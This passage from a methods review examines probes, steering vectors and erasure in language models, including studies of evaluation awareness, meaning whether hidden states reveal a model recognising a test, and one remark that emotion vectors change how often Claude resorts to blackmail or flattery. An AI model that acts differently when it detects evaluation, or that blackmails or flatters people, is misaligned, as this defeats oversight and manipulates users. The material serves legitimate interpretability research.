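*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that crossed data can expose a shortcut and also help a probe avoid it. The paper studied evaluation awareness, meaning whether hidden states distinguish a test from ordinary use. Test prompts tend to look like benchmark questions and ordinary prompts like chat messages. A standard probe at layer 24 classified 94.5% of ordinary prompts as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark format. A probe trained on pairs in which format varied independently of context reduced this error to 7.2%, and it also recognised every test prompt written in a casual format. Rewriting might leave other traces that a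 probe can use, but the result is still more informative than removing format by regression, because the second probe had a fair chance to learn the distinction without relying on format.

### One concept in 36 wordings

Crossing topic and format does not control for the wording of the researcher's prompts. To get a direction for a trait, researchers often add one text to some prompts and an opposite text to others, then subtract one group's mean hidden state from the other's. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much the direction depends on the choice of those texts, again for evaluation awareness. He wrote six texts announcing an evaluation and six describing ordinary deployment, and put them around identical task text, which gave 36 pairs.

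He scored each direction by how well it separated 400 other prompts, labelled as tests or deployment. The score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3. Earlier studies had used scores like this to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. The table shows four sizes of Qwen2.5, with the same evaluation text in every row:

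| Deployment text | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| a model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| a private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the first text would report that awareness grows with size, but using only the third would lead to the opposite conclusion. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Two published studies disagreed about the sign, and both of their correlations fall within the range of these 36.

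A correlation over four models is very noisy, and chance alone would often produce both positive and negative values. Noël therefore split the 400 scoring prompts into halves and computed each pair's trend in each half. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for using only half the prompts, so the wording has a reproducible effect. Both signs also appeared in six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2.

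The directions also depended more on the wording of the texts than on the task. Two directions computed from the same pair of texts on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Using only the last prompt token, the similarities were 0.98 and 0.35. The different wordings still share something, since the angle is well below 90 degrees. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a part common to all of them, 40% to the evaluation text and 32% to the deployment text.

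However, his texts differ in more than phrasing. One describes an agent in the middle of a job and the other an assistant in a private chat, and a model may well represent these situations differently. Closer paraphrases would probably give more similar directions. But a researcher who uses a single pair can't know how much of the resulting direction reflects the concept and how much reflects the situation described.

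A style study that relies on the prompts "be confident" and "hedge" has the same problem. Its direction may include caution, politeness or a tendency to refuse as well as epistemic tone. Computing the direction over a thousand questions would make it very stable, and that stability could be mistaken for evidence that it represents hedging. To test whether it does, a study needs several wordings, such as "say how sure you are", "use words like 'may' where they fit" and "write as a careful scientist would".

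Directions derived from differently worded prompts can still steer a model. In *PERSONA*, personality steering on Llama-3-8B remained effective when smaller language models wrote the contrasting prompts. This is compatible with Noël's result, because the test measured the effect on the output rather than the similarity of the directions, and two directions 68 degrees apart can both push a model towards the same trait.

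The wording of test prompts also matters. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes to classify moral scenarios under five ethical frameworks. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with the original ones. They conclude that the probes relied partly on the benchmark's templates. A style study could run the same check, but a reworded question may get an answer in a different style, so the researcher has to generate a new answer to each rewording and compare the prediction with that answer.

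### How much of a score belongs to the model

Noël uses variance components to divide differences in scores among their sources. An invented example with two models and two wordings shows the idea:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| **Average** | **0.22** | **0.16** | **0.19** |

Each model's average is 0.01 from the overall average, and each wording's is 0.03 from it. Adding these effects predicts 0.19 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.23 for Model A with the first wording. The actual score is 0.30, so 0.07 is left over. This remainder is the interaction, meaning that the two models respond differently to the two wordings. Squaring the three numbers gives the shares of the variance:

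| Source | Size of effect | Squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| model | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2% |
| wording | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 15% |
| interaction | 0.07 | 0.0049 | 83% |

Noël's analysis also includes the test prompts as a source of variation. For the four Qwen2.5 models, the model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores, and much of the rest lay in the interaction between model and wording. With k wordings and n blocks of test prompts, the reliability of a comparison between models is

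V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × wording)/k + V(model × prompts)/n + V(rest)/(kn)]

where each V is a variance. A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores reflect only real differences between models. With one wording it was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because they leave the wording term untouched, whereas unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would reach the conventional standard of 0.80 if models differ as much as published scores imply.

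The 0.8% comes from only four models in one family. The model's share was also small in Qwen3 (3.2%) and OLMo-2 (13.1%), but its exact size varied between families. Noël also wrote 12 implementations that fit the same published description but differed in details such as which layers to search and whether to drop blank tokens. When he added implementation to the analysis, it had the largest single share, at 27.5%. During the project, a change in how a file encoded line breaks reversed the sign of a headline result.

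Most probing studies of style compare layers within one model rather than different models, but the same calculation applies to layers. If layers respond differently to different wordings, the layer that best distinguishes "be confident" from "hedge" may not be the best one for another pair of wordings.

### Directions without the concept

Noël's 400 scoring prompts also contained a shortcut. The test prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" for the test prompts and "write" for the deployment prompts. Any direction related to format would therefore score well, even if it had nothing to do with evaluation.

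To measure this, he built directions in the usual way but removed their meaning. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the hidden states of the two prompts in pair i, the usual direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. The control gives each difference a random sign:

d = (1/n) [s₁(a₁ − b₁) + s₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + sₙ(aₙ − bₙ)], where each s is +1 or −1

The control then goes through the same scoring and the same search over layers. Noël repeated this 200 times under each of two prompt layouts, using directions that Manek had published for four Qwen2.5 models. The control's average score was between 70% and 116% of the published direction's score. The published direction beat the control by two standard deviations for one model in one layout, and for two different models in the other.

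The control scores so well partly because the method picks the best layer and ignores the sign, and partly because the two groups of prompts differ along so many directions that even an arbitrary one separates them somewhat. A published score may still reflect real signal when the control is high, but only a clear margin over the control would show it. To run the control for formality, a researcher would flip the signs of formal-minus-casual differences and measure how well the resulting directions predict the register of new responses.

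The strength of a shortcut can also change with depth. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to detect whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training, and estimated how well surface differences alone could separate two sets of text at each layer. In one comparison, this accuracy varied by 29.1 percentage points between layers, and the variation tended to be larger when the texts differed more. A peak in the middle or late layers may therefore reflect the shortcut rather than style. A study that claims style is clearest at a certain depth should plot probe accuracy by layer for topic or format as well as for style.

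Subtracting one curve from the other ignores the baseline's own error. When Braun took that error into account, the p-value of his only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. He also requires that a reader who sees only the text be unable to tell which set an item came from. This is too strict for output style, since prompts that lead to formal answers often read differently from other prompts. The realistic aim is to match prompts on what shouldn't matter, such as topic and layout.

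### Personas

Researchers usually extract directions while a chat model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on which persona the model was prompted to adopt, and that these differences were associated with differences in how well steering and probes worked. A hedging direction extracted from the default assistant may therefore predict poorly when the system prompt asks for a blunt detective or a nervous student. Changing output style is one of the main purposes of such prompts.

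Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found that some information carries over between personas. They trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B to predict which tasks the default assistant prefers, then applied it to hidden states from other personas. Its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the preferences of an "evil" persona. A probe that merely repeated the assistant's preferences would have had a correlation of −0.15. This is good evidence of a shared component, though it explains only about 6% of the variance. Preferences between tasks also differ from style, so the amount of transfer could be different for tone.

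How closely trait directions align also depends on which traits the researcher chooses. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compared three sets of traits in three model families. Traits from two established personality frameworks gave nearly perpendicular directions, while an ad hoc collection gave substantially correlated ones. If the directions for "warm" and "polite" lie close together, this may therefore be due as much to the choice of styles as to the model.

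### Holding out topics, templates and datasets

A crossed dataset doesn't help much if the same topics and templates appear in training and testing, so Gilg and colleagues held out whole topics from their set of 14. The correlation between predicted and actual preferences fell from 0.87 to 0.83 for Gemma and from 0.94 to 0.87 for Qwen-3.5-122B. Topic therefore explained some of the original correlation, but far from all of it.

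Holding out templates is harder when one language model wrote all the examples. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) used pairs of texts with matching sentence structure to stop the label from leaking into the examples, but it warns that test accuracy may not reflect performance on truly new data because the same model and prompt generated every example. Persona studies can at least use separate prompts to build and test a direction, as *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) does, but a broader test would use prompts from another source.

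Testing a probe on another dataset can reveal that one label covers several things. Mahadik and Skapars (*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, 2026) trained probes for sycophancy on five datasets using Llama 3.2 3B. The datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between them. Reducing each hidden state to three coordinates taken from persona directions improved most transfers between datasets but worsened some scores within a dataset. Hedging in trivia answers and hedging in medical advice might well split the same way.

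An unreviewed 2026 forum post by a single author illustrates both format control and held-out topics. The author asked Llama 3.2 3B to explain everyday subjects in five ways, such as by analogy or by Socratic questioning, and told it to write flowing paragraphs every time. Each topic appeared with all five instructions, and a classifier trained on the model's internal features was always tested on topics missing from its training data. It identified the right instruction about 70% of the time, against 20% for guessing, but a classifier using word counts came within about two points. After a further training step, the internal features reached 78% and the word counts only 14%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the word-count classifier had badly overfitted. The features came from the whole of generation, so the experiment tests detecting a style rather than predicting one. It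 used one small model and roughly twenty texts per instruction, so it is more useful as an example of design than as evidence.

Topics and wordings can be held out together. Suppose a researcher has 40 topics and ten pairs of wordings, each with a formal and a casual version, which makes 800 prompts:

| Prompts | Number | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| 32 topics, 8 wording pairs | 512 | nothing, as these are the training data |
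| 8 new topics, same wording pairs | 128 | the probe doesn't depend on familiar topics |
| same topics, 2 new wording pairs | 128 | the probe doesn't depend on familiar wordings |
| 8 new topics, 2 new wording pairs | 32 | it depends on neither |

If accuracy is 90% on new topics and 60% on new wordings, the probe has mostly learned the wordings. Thirty-two prompts are too few for a precise estimate in the last row, but the researcher can divide the topics and the wordings into five groups each and test on each of the 25 combinations in turn, so that every prompt is tested once with both its topic and its wording new to the probe. A text-only classifier should be tested the same way.

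### Matching length

Length needs separate treatment because it can be both a shortcut in the prompt and a feature of the response. Prompt length is fairly simple to control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in length, style and topic, and tests it on four separate datasets. A style study can do the same with prompts that ask for formal and casual answers.

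Responses are harder to control. If a model's formal answers are usually longer, a probe can predict formality by predicting length. Dong and colleagues showed that length can be predicted from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The researcher could pair each formal response with a casual one of similar length and test the probe only on those pairs. However, this selects unusually short formal answers and unusually long casual ones, and a probe may do worse on them because they are unusual. Reporting the probe's scores on both the full set of responses and the matched pairs shows how much its performance depends on length. Training a second probe on matched pairs shows whether the hidden states predict formality when length doesn't help.

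## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can pass every control described so far and still detect something that has no effect on the response. Suppose a probe predicts the formality of answers on new topics and wordings, with length matched, and beats a strong text classifier. The hidden state at the end of the prompt contains information about formality, but the model may not use it when it writes. To test this, researchers erase a direction from the hidden state or add one, and check whether the output changes.

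### Information with no effect on the output

The argument that a probe can decode information the model doesn't use goes back to two papers from 2021. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built the training data so that certain grammatical properties, such as verb tense, did not help with the task. Probes still decoded these properties well above chance, partly because the pretrained word vectors already contained them.

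In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed grammatical properties from BERT's hidden states and measured how much worse the model became at guessing masked words. How well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much removing that property worsened the guesses.

The same could happen with style. If a prompt begins "Dear Sir", a model can attend directly to those words when it generates "Yours faithfully" at the end of its reply. A probe could also read the register from the hidden state at the last prompt token, but that copy of the information might not affect the closing. Mudarisov and colleagues found that most directions in a hidden state hardly affect the next token, so a hidden state could hold many such copies.

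### Erasing a direction

The older of two common methods for erasing a property is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). The researcher trains a linear classifier with weights w, then subtracts from every hidden state its component along w:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

The researcher then trains a new classifier on the edited states, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common label.

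LEACE, from Belrose and colleagues (2023), does the job in one step. For two classes, let d be the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Then

h′ = h − s·d, where s = dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

This edit makes the two class means identical, so no linear classifier can do better than guessing on the data used to fit the edit. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit does this with a smaller average squared change.

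The four training points from the earlier comparison of probe directions show the difference. In that comparison, formality moved a hidden state by (2, 0) or (−2, 0), and topic moved it by (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

| Hidden state | Reply | Topic | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | formal | A | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | formal | B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
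| (−1, 1) | casual | A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−3, −1) | casual | B | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

After one round of INLP, a classifier can still identify two of the four replies, so the method runs again and removes the topic along with the formality. LEACE measures formality with the logistic score, x − y, but subtracts along the difference of means, which leaves exactly the topic part of each point. INLP does far less damage to a real hidden state because it has thousands of dimensions, but each extra round can still remove something that is only correlated with the label.

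No edit can avoid this problem if the label is correlated with another feature in the data. If all the formal replies are about tax, LEACE also removes some of the information about topic. Elazar and colleagues checked for such damage by giving the removed labels back to the model and retraining its later layers. If performance recovers, the loss came from removing the property rather than from other damage caused by the edit.

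### Measuring the change in output

To test whether a model uses the information, the researcher applies the edit while the model writes. In an invented example, 2% of the tokens are contractions when a prompt asks for a formal reply and 8% when it asks for a casual one. If removing five register directions changes these rates to 4% and 6%, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 2. Removing five random directions should leave it near 6. The researcher also has to check that the text is still fluent, because the gap would also disappear if the edit made the model write nonsense.

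Removing random directions is a weak control because it changes the hidden states very little. Removing k random directions from a vector with n entries removes on average k/n of its squared length, which is 0.12% for five directions and 4,096 entries. Removing almost any directions along which the hidden states vary would change them more. A better control is to remove either the same number of directions, obtained by the same procedure from shuffled labels, or directions for an unrelated property that account for as much of the variance.

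An unchanged output is also ambiguous. Linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces, and if the researcher edits only one layer or one token, later layers can use attention to recover the information from earlier tokens, such as "Dear Sir" in the prompt. Belrose and colleagues therefore also erase a concept at every layer.

### Erasing tone at every layer

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) erased tone at every layer of three chat models. They had GPT-4o describe each of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. It wrote each version in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences, including specialists and children, which made 3,536 texts. Every event appears in every tone, so a text's topic doesn't indicate its tone.

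The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of each text and subtracted the negative version's from the positive version's. They removed the average of these differences, a direction for sentiment that all tones share. The remaining differences still depended on tone. The averages for the four tones span three dimensions, which the researchers estimated from 155 events and erased from the hidden states of 33 others. They then combined three measures of how distinguishable the tones were to determine how much of the tone signal was left.

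| Model | Tone left after erasing tone directions | After erasing shuffled-label directions | Audience left after erasing audience directions | After erasing shuffled-label directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46% | 97% | 54% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 98% | 64% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B | 50% | 98% | 61% | 99% |

These are medians across layers, and erasing three random directions left 100% in every case. The targeted erasure removed more of the signal than either control at every layer of all three models. The tone directions therefore carry over to new events. Roughly half the signal survived, but part of that may be chance, since a classifier guessing among four tones is right a quarter of the time.

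The researchers erased the directions from stored hidden states and then measured those same states, so the model never generated text with those directions erased. The result shows where tone can be read, but it is not evidence that the model uses that information. Du and colleagues used steering to test whether it does.

### Adding a direction

As in the experiments on hedging, the researcher steers the model by adding αv to the hidden state while the model writes. The vector v is usually a difference of means, and α sets the strength. The researcher also chooses which layers and tokens to edit. Published strengths are hard to compare because some studies use vectors of length 1, some use raw differences, and some scale by the size of the hidden state. Steering several layers also increases the effect, because the additions accumulate.

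A large α makes the hidden state unlike those the later layers received in training, and the text becomes incoherent. Most studies use another model to measure this, but *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) used human judgments. The study computed "style vectors" for six emotions from about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments. Each vector is the mean hidden state for the target emotion minus the mean for the other categories. The study added each vector at every layer of a version of Llama-3-8B, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35.

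The model answered 19 prompts, such as "Compare the quality of coffee and tea". After exclusions, 190 native English speakers took part, ten for each prompt. Each person read 48 texts and rated six emotions and comprehensibility from 0 to 7. The table shows average ratings as the strength rises from 0 to 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35:

| Target emotion | Rating of the target emotion | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|
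| anger | 0.91 → 1.63 → 2.95 → 3.10 | 5.91 → 5.66 → 5.16 → 4.10 |
| disgust | 0.75 → 1.98 → 4.54 → 4.86 | 5.83 → 5.70 → 4.66 → 2.77 |
| fear | 0.85 → 2.17 → 4.03 → 4.80 | 5.79 → 5.69 → 5.22 → 4.11 |

Joy rose from 2.57 to a peak of 4.63 and sadness from 1.35 to 3.68, both with only a slight loss of comprehensibility. Surprise did not rise. A shortage of examples does not explain this, because the dataset had seven times as many comments labelled surprise as fear.

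Diallo and colleagues recommend a steering strength of about 0.15, which hardly affects comprehensibility. At that strength, readers' ratings of the target emotion rise by a modest 0.7 to 1.3 points on a 7-point scale. The large changes in disgust and fear occur at strengths that also make the text harder to follow. The effect size for steering strength is 0.291, averaged over all six target emotions. The abstract gives larger effect sizes, such as 0.616 for disgust, but these measure how much ratings differ between texts steered towards different emotions.

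The vectors are not very specific either. Steering towards anger raised perceived anger by 2.2 points and perceived disgust by 2.0. An automatic emotion classifier's disgust score for these texts also rose, from 0.2 to just over 0.5, which was more than the rise in its anger score, from about 0.05 to 0.2. For most other targets, the classifier's scores for the remaining emotions stayed level or fell, although human raters perceived increases in some of them, such as sadness in texts steered towards fear. The classifier's scores for the target emotions correlated fairly closely with the human ratings (0.78 on average).

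Steering also changed what the texts described. When the prompt asked for a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unsteered model described neon clothes, spaghetti and board games. Steered toward anger at 0.2, it described a family too poor to buy a washing machine or new clothes for the children. Steered toward joy at 0.3, it described a family spending the afternoon in the park. Much of this is a change of content rather than style, as this report defines style. It probably happened because the steering vectors came from GoEmotions comments, where angry comments differ from joyful ones in subject as well as wording.

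### What a random direction can do

Diallo and colleagues did not steer with random vectors. Their six emotion vectors partly serve as controls for one another, because at full strength the disgust vector produced a disgust rating of 4.86 and the fear vector only 1.18. But without a random vector of the same size, it's unclear how much of the loss in comprehensibility comes from the vector's direction and how much from its size.

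Sahoo and colleagues, whose probe could not tell types of reasoning from benchmark formats, show why the control is necessary. They took at most 15 tasks that Qwen3-14B had got wrong and steered the model from one type of reasoning towards another at layer 32. The model then got 40% of them right, compared with an average of 31.7% when they steered with random directions of the same size. Some correct answers are expected by chance, because steering that only made the model guess again would correct a quarter of the four-option questions and half of the two-option ones.

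They repeated the random steering with N = 20 directions and counted the number, k, that did at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

The reported p of 0.286 is 6/21, so five of the 20 random directions matched or beat the real direction. Adding 1 to both the 5 and the 20 counts the real direction as one of the candidates and keeps p above 0. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so the real direction has to beat all of them to reach the 5% level. Reaching the 1% level takes at least 99 random directions. A researcher who steers at each of 40 layers and divides the 5% threshold by 40 needs at least 799.

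Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the geometry has no functional link to the type of reasoning. The test has only 15 tasks, which is too few to support that conclusion. One more correct answer moves the score by almost 7 points, so the test could easily miss a useful direction.

Random directions are also a useful baseline for probes. Du and colleagues had a person write formal and casual versions of 20 sentences, and their formality direction put 18 of the 20 pairs in the right order. If each pair were an independent coin toss, the chance of getting at least 18 right would be about 0.0002. Among 2,000 random directions, the share that did as well was 0.0045, more than 20 times higher. The pairs are not independent, because formal sentences tend to differ from casual ones in similar ways, so a random direction that orders one pair correctly will often order others correctly too.

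### Steering against the prompt

Du and colleagues steered tone in Llama-3-8B and used four controls. They asked the model for one sentence about an event in a particular tone, then pushed it towards a different tone while it wrote. They took the direction from finished texts, removed its overlap with the shared sentiment direction and added it at layer 20 of 32. Their stated strength of 50 makes the push 50 times as long as the root mean square of the hidden state's 4,096 entries, which is the hidden state's length divided by 64. The push is therefore about 0.78 times as long as the hidden state and turns it by roughly 38 degrees if the two are perpendicular.

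They kept the 152 of 160 prompts for which the unsteered output matched the requested tone. GPT-4o then compared each steered sentence with four alternatives without knowing which was which:

| Compared with | Steered sentence closer to the target tone | Tie | Alternative closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 142 | 9 | 1 |
| random direction | 142 | 9 | 1 |
| direction for a wrong tone | 134 | 6 | 12 |
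| direction for the opposite tone | 146 | 6 | 0 |

The hardest comparison is with a direction for another tone, because that also changes the style. The intended direction still won 134 of 152 times, and nine of its 12 losses came from attempts to make enthusiastic sentences restrained. Leaving the model alone, adding a random vector and pushing towards the opposite tone all tend to keep the tone that the prompt asked for, so beating them mostly shows that the push did something. The event's good or bad outcome stayed the same in 150 of the 152 sentences, so the push came closer to changing only the style than it did with the 1980s family. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, gave similar results on the same outputs.

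In a smaller experiment with 20 prompts, steering towards child-friendly wording beat steering in a random direction 19 times. But five of the 20 outputs steered towards child-friendly wording had formatting faults or similar flaws, as did four of the randomly steered outputs. Most of this damage therefore seems to come from how strongly the model was steered, rather than in which direction.

These experiments are good evidence that the tone direction can change how Llama writes. They used single sentences and AI judges, and no one has yet reported the same test on answers of several paragraphs.

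### Emotion concepts in Claude

A stronger test would compare how the model behaves when researchers add a direction with how it behaves when that direction is naturally active. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. The Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, using the same 100 topics for each emotion. They averaged the hidden states within each story and subtracted the mean across emotions. To reduce confounds, they also removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies.

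To test whether these vectors affect the output, they gave the model pairs of activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping to defraud the elderly, and asked which it would prefer. From 4,032 pairs they computed an Elo score, the rating used for chess players, for each of 64 activities. They also measured how strongly each emotion vector activated on the words describing an activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

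Next they scaled the vectors to half the typical length of a hidden state and added them to the words of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance against another would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the correlation observed without steering predicted the effect of steering well (r = 0.85).

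That agreement is better evidence than successful steering with a single vector, because the effect of adding each vector matches what its natural activity suggests. But the 35 vectors are far from 35 independent tests, since emotion vectors differ mainly in whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. Adding the "hostile" vector to the words "format data into tables" may also change what the task appears to involve. In addition, the measured output is a choice between A and B, not style. The researchers do report that steering produces text in line with each emotion, and that the vectors affect how often the model resorts to blackmail or flattery.

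The paper also tests prediction, using eight prompts in which the user's mood differed from the likely mood of the reply. Emotion-vector readings at the last token before the response correlated at 0.87 with readings averaged over the first 20 tokens of the response, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. This suggests that the state just before the response reflects the coming reply more than the user's mood. But the researchers measured the reply's emotion with the same vectors, so one hidden-state reading predicts another. Having people rate the replies would make this a test of style.

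### Why a successful push does not show normal use

Steering shows that a direction can change style. A model might never use that direction on ordinary prompts, for at least two reasons.

A steering experiment can mislead if α, the size of the push, is too large. If formal and casual prompts normally differ by a tenth of a hidden state's length along some direction, adding eight tenths tests a situation that never arises in normal use. Researchers can check for this problem by limiting α to the range found in unsteered responses.

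The other reason is that an added vector can affect the output directly. Much of what a researcher adds at layer 20 is still there when the final matrix converts the hidden state into word scores. Sofroniew and colleagues passed their emotion vectors through that matrix and found that "sad" raised the scores of words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely". Adding that vector would make text sound sadder even if no later layer responded to it. Ji and colleagues' steering of hedging may also have worked this way.

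Erasing a direction tests whether the model normally uses it more directly than adding it does, but erasure can also damage correlated features. The two tests therefore work best together. If adding a formality direction makes replies more formal, and erasing it makes the model worse at following requests for formality but no worse at understanding the topic, neither test's weakness alone explains both results.

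The best layer for a probe also may not be the best layer for steering. Sahoo and colleagues' probe was most accurate at layer 32 of 40, but steering changed the output more in early layers. Even there, it had no more effect than steering in random directions. An early change passes through more layers, which can amplify it. A late layer may mainly collect results that earlier layers have already used, in which case a probe would do well there but an intervention would come too late. So a peak in probe accuracy in the late layers doesn't show that those layers determine the style.

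### Likely answers instead of concepts

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a more general challenge in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that directions for properties such as correctness, bias and safety mostly track how likely the model is to give each answer.

An answer basin is the set of all continuations that lead to the same answer, and its mass is their total probability. If 70% of a model's solutions to a problem end in 12 and 30% end in 15, the masses are 0.7 and 0.3. The concentration of the answers is the sum of the squared masses, here 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and it reaches 1 when every solution gives the same answer. The hypothesis is that the hidden state at the end of the question reflects this concentration, and that the state at the end of an answer reflects the mass of that answer's basin.

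Yu and colleagues trained correctness probes on four Qwen and Gemma models, using pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Probes trained on pairs where the model gave the right answer more probability beat a simple baseline on new questions, but probes trained on pairs where it gave the wrong answer more probability fell below that baseline, even though the labels meant the same thing in both cases. This happened in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

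They also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, with the likelier one as the positive case. These probes had never seen a correct answer, but they were good at picking one on the science questions in ARC-Challenge:

| Method of choosing an answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| highest average token probability | 50.0% | 65.4% |
| probe trained on answer pairs that differ widely in mass | 79.4% | 86.6% |
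| probe trained on wrong answers only | 78.0% | 83.3% |

Since these models usually give right answers more probability, a probe for likely answers works as a probe for correct ones.

In the most surprising experiment, the researchers built a steering vector from right answers minus wrong ones and added it to Gemma-3-4B. The vector gave more help to whichever answer the model already leaned towards, even when that answer was wrong.

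If this applied to style, a "formality" direction might track whichever register the model was about to use. A probe trained mostly on business emails, where formal replies are more likely, would learn to detect likely replies rather than formal ones, and adding its direction in a casual chat would make the reply more casual.

In each of the two training conditions, an answer's probability correlates perfectly with its label, so it is a shortcut like the benchmark format in Sahoo and colleagues' study. The results show that a probe will use this shortcut when it is available, but not that a probe trained on an even mix of the two kinds of pair would have nothing else to learn. The steering vectors have the same weakness, because the researchers built them only from questions on which the right answer was also the more likely one.

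The effect was also weaker in free-form text. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote out full solutions to school maths problems, the probe trained on likely right answers chose a correct solution for 78.7% of 188 new problems. The probe trained on unlikely right answers did so for 70.7%, a drop in accuracy rather than a reversal. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their experiments use fixed lists of answers and that open-ended tasks need better methods for grouping answers. Style has no fixed list, since replies range continuously from casual to formal, and researchers would have to decide for themselves how to divide them into basins.

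For hedging, the concentration of answers is a plausible rival explanation, because a model may hedge when its answers differ. But Ji and colleagues found that hedging was only loosely related to the spread of answers, so concentration is unlikely to be the full explanation.

Du and colleagues' steering experiment is the best evidence against the idea that a tone direction merely strengthens the likelier response. Without steering, the model wrote in the requested tone, so that tone was presumably the likelier one, and strengthening it would not have changed the tone. But the formal direction made casual sentences formal, and the casual direction did the reverse. However, the researchers did not measure how likely each tone was. A direct test would measure this by sampling perhaps 30 replies to each prompt. It would then build the direction from equal numbers of prompts with mostly formal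 and mostly casual replies, and steer the model on both groups. If the direction tracks formality, replies should become more formal in both groups, but if it tracks likelihood, replies in the casual group should become more casual.
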